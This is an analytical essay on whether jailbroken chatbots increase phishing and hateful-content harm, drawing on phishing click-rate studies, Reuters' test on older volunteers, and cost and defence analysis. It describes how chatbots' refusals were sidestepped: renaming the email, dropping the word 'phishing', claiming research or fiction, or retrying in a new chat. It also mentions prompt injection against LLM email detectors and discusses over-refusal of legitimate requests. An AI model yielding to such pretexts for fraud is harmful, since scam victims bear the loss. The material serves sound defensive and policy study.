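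Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people around a university and sent each of them one of four emails offering a gift card for the same coffee chain. The first was an ordinary phishing email, GPT-4 wrote the second, people following published rules for deceptive emails wrote the third, and the fourth combined GPT-4 with those rules. At first, ChatGPT wrote the email when the team said it was doing research. After an update, it refused until the team gave the email a harmless name.

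In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) also automated the reconnaissance. GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, so the weakness that OpenAI had found in GPT-4 had largely gone within two years. The models never refused to do the research. Most refused to write an email described as phishing, but they usually complied when the request left out the word.

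The largest of the three studies, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. The team imagined a criminal who avoids commercial chatbots for fear of detection, so they ran open models with at most 14 billion parameters on a single graphics card. A program looked up each email address on the web, and the models turned the results into a profile and an email. For comparison, a senior researcher personalised 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The attack needed no jailbreak, although the team used GPT-4o to write invented examples for training one of the models.

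| Share of recipients who clicked | Ordinary phishing email | Written by experts | Written by models | Models with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% | not tested |

In the 2023 row, the lower figures include everyone, and the higher ones leave out people who never responded to the researchers. The rows can't be compared because the 2024 volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, while the German university had warned its staff about the exercise a week in advance.

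The 2024 tie between experts and models is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had about 25 people, so an observed click rate of 54% could reflect a true rate of about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the tool wrote a separate one for each person. When the German researcher wrote a separate email to each person, those emails drew more than twice as many clicks as the models' emails.

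Using GPT-4o to write a generic email did not increase clicks. Czybik and colleagues found that 3.7% of recipients clicked, slightly fewer than for the generic email written by people. Personalisation did increase clicks. The team says it almost tripled the click rate, but that probably overstates the effect, because most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and such people clicked less. As a check, the team also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and their click rates averaged about 6%. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore raised the rate from about 6% to 10%, a smaller gain but still too large to attribute to chance.

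### What automation saves

Models have a much clearer advantage in cost. The German team spent about $120 on 4,010 emails, or three cents each. At a 10% click rate, that is 30 cents per click. The team's researcher needed seven minutes per email and got a click from 24% of them, which is 29 minutes of skilled work per click.

Hazell explains why the cost per email matters. An attacker who writes by hand has to choose wealthy or powerful targets, but a cheap enough email makes it worthwhile to target ordinary people individually. A targeted email pays off on average if

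p × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that it leads to a theft, *L* is the average amount stolen and *c* is the cost of the email. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one target by hand, against four cents for the automated version. At $1.80 an hour, the low wage that Kang and colleagues used in their estimate, 34 minutes cost $1.02. If one email in 1,000 leads to a theft, writing by hand pays only when the average theft exceeds $1,020, while the automated version pays from $40.

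At the open models' price of three cents, the threshold would be $30. Automation makes personal fraud against ordinary people affordable, but an offender can automate it without a jailbreak. Jailbreaking a commercial model may still improve quality. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the models Czybik and colleagues ran themselves.

### The test on older volunteers

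For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), reporters tested six chatbots by having them write scam emails aimed at older people. Fred Heiding helped them send nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked. The team sent 268 emails in total, so 4.5% of emails led to a click.

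The test had no emails written by people, so it can't show what the chatbots added. The nearest comparison is with the simulated scams that clients of Proofpoint, a security company, send to their own employees. About 5.8% of those emails succeeded. The reporters had picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, which raises the test's click rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may lower it. Reuters also warns against ranking the chatbots by clicks, since the test wasn't designed for that.

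The reporters easily got the chatbots to write phishing emails. The chatbots mostly refused requests that made the fraud obvious, but complied when the reporters asked again politely or claimed to be researching phishing or writing a novel about scammers. Grok refused one request, then fulfilled it a few minutes later in a new conversation. Meta's chatbot wrote one of the emails without a jailbreak, in reply to a prompt that openly stated the aim of taking people's money.

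Heiding and Lermen also sent 40 prompts to each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. Each of the other four complied with 70% or more of the prompts in at least one of the four styles tested. One style left out any criminal purpose, for example by asking for a message from a grandchild who urgently needs money. Such a request may come from a fraudster or from someone with a legitimate use for the message.

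None of these experiments required a prompt as elaborate as the one Adversa AI wrote for GPT-4 in 2023. Simple pretexts worked, and so did requests that gave no particular grounds for refusal.

### What criminals do with chatbots

Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, role-play and compose believable answers to victims' questions. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, called it "the most-used AI tool" for scammers. Translation and small talk are ordinary uses, so most of this probably required no jailbreak. Their accounts also suggest that chatbots may help fraudsters more with the long conversation after the first message than with writing that message.

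Developers report similar misuse. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Reuters that people use Claude to make their messages more believable and to help with the rest of a fraud. Anthropic says it has banned scammers. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, according to Heiding and Lermen. These reports show that offenders use commercial chatbots, but they cover only those whom the developers caught, and the developers can't count people who run open models at home.

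Abnormal Security, an email security company, told SC Media in 2024 that two major criminal forums had sections devoted to misusing AI. Most of the prompts it found there resembled DAN or told ChatGPT that it was in some kind of test. The company said criminals used jailbroken chatbots mainly for social engineering, and it had identified five email campaigns in 2023 that were "likely" written by chatbots. Darktrace, another security company, reported that novel social engineering attacks on its customers rose by 135% between January and February 2023, and attributed the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both companies sell defences against the threat they describe. An email's wording is also poor evidence that a machine wrote it, and a rise over two months could have many causes.

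National totals don't show how much bypasses add to phishing either. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only a little over a year of that period.

### From the email to the money

The experiments stop at the click, while a fraudster needs several more things to go right. Roughly, the chance that an email leads to a loss is

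P(loss) = P(delivered) × P(click | delivered) × P(details given | click) × P(money taken | details given).

Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 emails. Half arrive, 4% of those draw a click, a quarter of the people who click enter their details, and the fraudster can use a tenth of those details. That makes five victims. If better writing raised the click rate to 10%, there would be 12 or 13. But if the mail system let through only 5% of the emails, the better-written version would produce only about one victim.

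A chatbot can't supply most of what the other stages require. To reach the inbox, the fraudster needs a sending address that mail systems trust, such as a stolen account. To collect the money, the fraudster needs a bank account that can't be traced to its owner, and the victim's bank must not stop the payment. An 85-year-old retired doctor who volunteered in the Reuters test had nearly lost $200 to a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the charge after he gave his card details.

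Defences at these stages work the same way whether a jailbroken chatbot, an open model or a person wrote the email. The Canadian bank BMO blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month. Spam filters do much worse against personalised emails from an unfamiliar source. Czybik and colleagues had their server exempted from the university's spam filter during the experiment. When they ran the emails through the filter separately, it flagged one of 3,949. They note that the filter could have recognised the campaign by its sender names once someone had noticed them, so an attacker who reuses names or addresses is easier to stop.

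Language models may make better filters. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and didn't flag any of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to measure the false alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would be unusable in an office, yet it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Most of the phishing emails also came from the team's own tool, so they were more alike than emails from many different criminals would be.

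A model's verdict on an email can also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 study, Claude identified the malicious intention of a quarter of GPT-4's emails when the team asked what each was for, and of all of them when the team asked whether each was suspicious. Google's Bard often rated an email as more suspicious each time the team repeated the question, until it rated even harmless emails as certainly suspicious. Attackers can test their emails on the same models before sending them, and can hide instructions to the detector in an email (prompt injection).

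Heiding and Lermen put more trust in authentication, which checks who sent an email and ignores how it reads. Usually, the sender's mail server attaches a cryptographic signature, and the recipient's server checks it against a key published by the sender's domain. This makes it hard for a stranger to send email from a bank's real domain. The stranger can still register a similar domain and correctly sign email from it, and email sent from a stolen account also passes the check. Heiding and Lermen therefore also want sellers of domain names to check buyers' identities. The 2024 experiment gives this approach some support, since participants who were suspicious most often mentioned the sender.

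Readers are losing one of their usual clues to a scam, bad grammar and spelling. In a survey for Which?'s *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams*, 54% of 1,235 members of the consumer group said they looked for such mistakes. Czybik and colleagues recommend training people to expect personalised emails, though they acknowledge that studies disagree about how well this works. They rely more on measures that limit the damage after a click. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and limiting employees to the files they need for their jobs exposes fewer files.

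### Hateful text and its audience

Someone who wants to post hateful text needs a chatbot even less, because a slur takes seconds to type and anyone can copy a racist slogan. In testing, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to write a comment recruiting people to al-Qaeda and a Twitter profile for a white nationalist. An early version wrote both, and the released version refused both. The refusals keep OpenAI from producing propaganda, but a white nationalist can write a profile in a minute without help.

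Adversarial prompts still get current models to produce hateful text. In 2026, Cisco tested models without the filters a finished product would have and found that single prompts succeeded more often for hate speech than for any other type of content.

Harm depends heavily on how many people read the text, so even a high success rate is weak evidence of harm. A chatbot can write 10,000 posts overnight, but it doesn't provide followers, and a social network may remove the posts or not recommend them. In most cases, audience size therefore probably limits harm more than the ability to produce text does. Three uses are at least partial exceptions.

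A bypass can help these campaigns avoid removal. Heiding and Lermen point out that email filters that look for known texts fail when every email is different. The same applies to a social network that deletes copies of a known post. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 would reword hatred of Jews so that Twitter would leave it up, and the released model still complied.

An easy supply of varied text also directly helps someone who is harassing a single person. The offender needs no audience but the victim, so 1,000 different messages can do more harm than one message sent 1,000 times, which is easier to block. The offender still needs accounts to send them from.

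The third is propaganda that argues a case, which takes more skill to write than abuse does. OpenAI's red teamers thought that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, although its invented facts were a handicap. OpenAI also cites studies in which political appeals written by the older GPT-3 were nearly as effective as those written by people. If the model only matches people, propagandists can work faster and more cheaply and reach readers in other languages, but their propaganda is no more persuasive. The red teamers also based their view on the text and didn't measure its effect on readers.

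### Deterrence, records and honest users

Critics argue that these filters mostly hinder honest people. Hazell thinks that building restrictions into a model will probably stifle both use and misuse, because it is hard to tell a request for a fraudulent email from one for a marketing campaign. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that defences against fraud often reject legitimate requests and grant illegitimate ones. The pretexts that worked for Reuters are true of many honest users, such as novelists and phishing researchers. If developers stopped accepting these explanations, they would turn those users away, while a fraudster could still ask for an ordinary email.

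Refusals can also be unfair. OpenAI warns that a model may refuse to write discriminatory text about one group but write it about another, and that refusals can create a false sense of assurance.

Abnormal Security, however, told SC Media that OpenAI's restrictions had made it harder to launch attacks with ChatGPT, and that criminals had responded by creating unrestricted chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT and offering them on the dark web. The company has no obvious commercial reason to credit a free safeguard. Criminals also collect jailbreaks on forums, which they would have little reason to do if an innocent request always gave them what they wanted. Refusals therefore make some offenders spend more time or money, particularly those who lack the skill to set up their own model.

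Competition makes developers less willing to restrict users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

Stored records of a chatbot's outputs may be more useful than refusals. Hazell suggests that a provider could search its stored outputs for a text used in a crime and help the police find the account that requested it. This would work even if the request had looked innocent, but only if the offender used the provider's service. Stricter refusals may push determined offenders towards open models, where nobody keeps such records, so the developer may learn less about the people it most wants to catch. This drawback is smallest when refusals stop people who ask openly for a scam and then give up.
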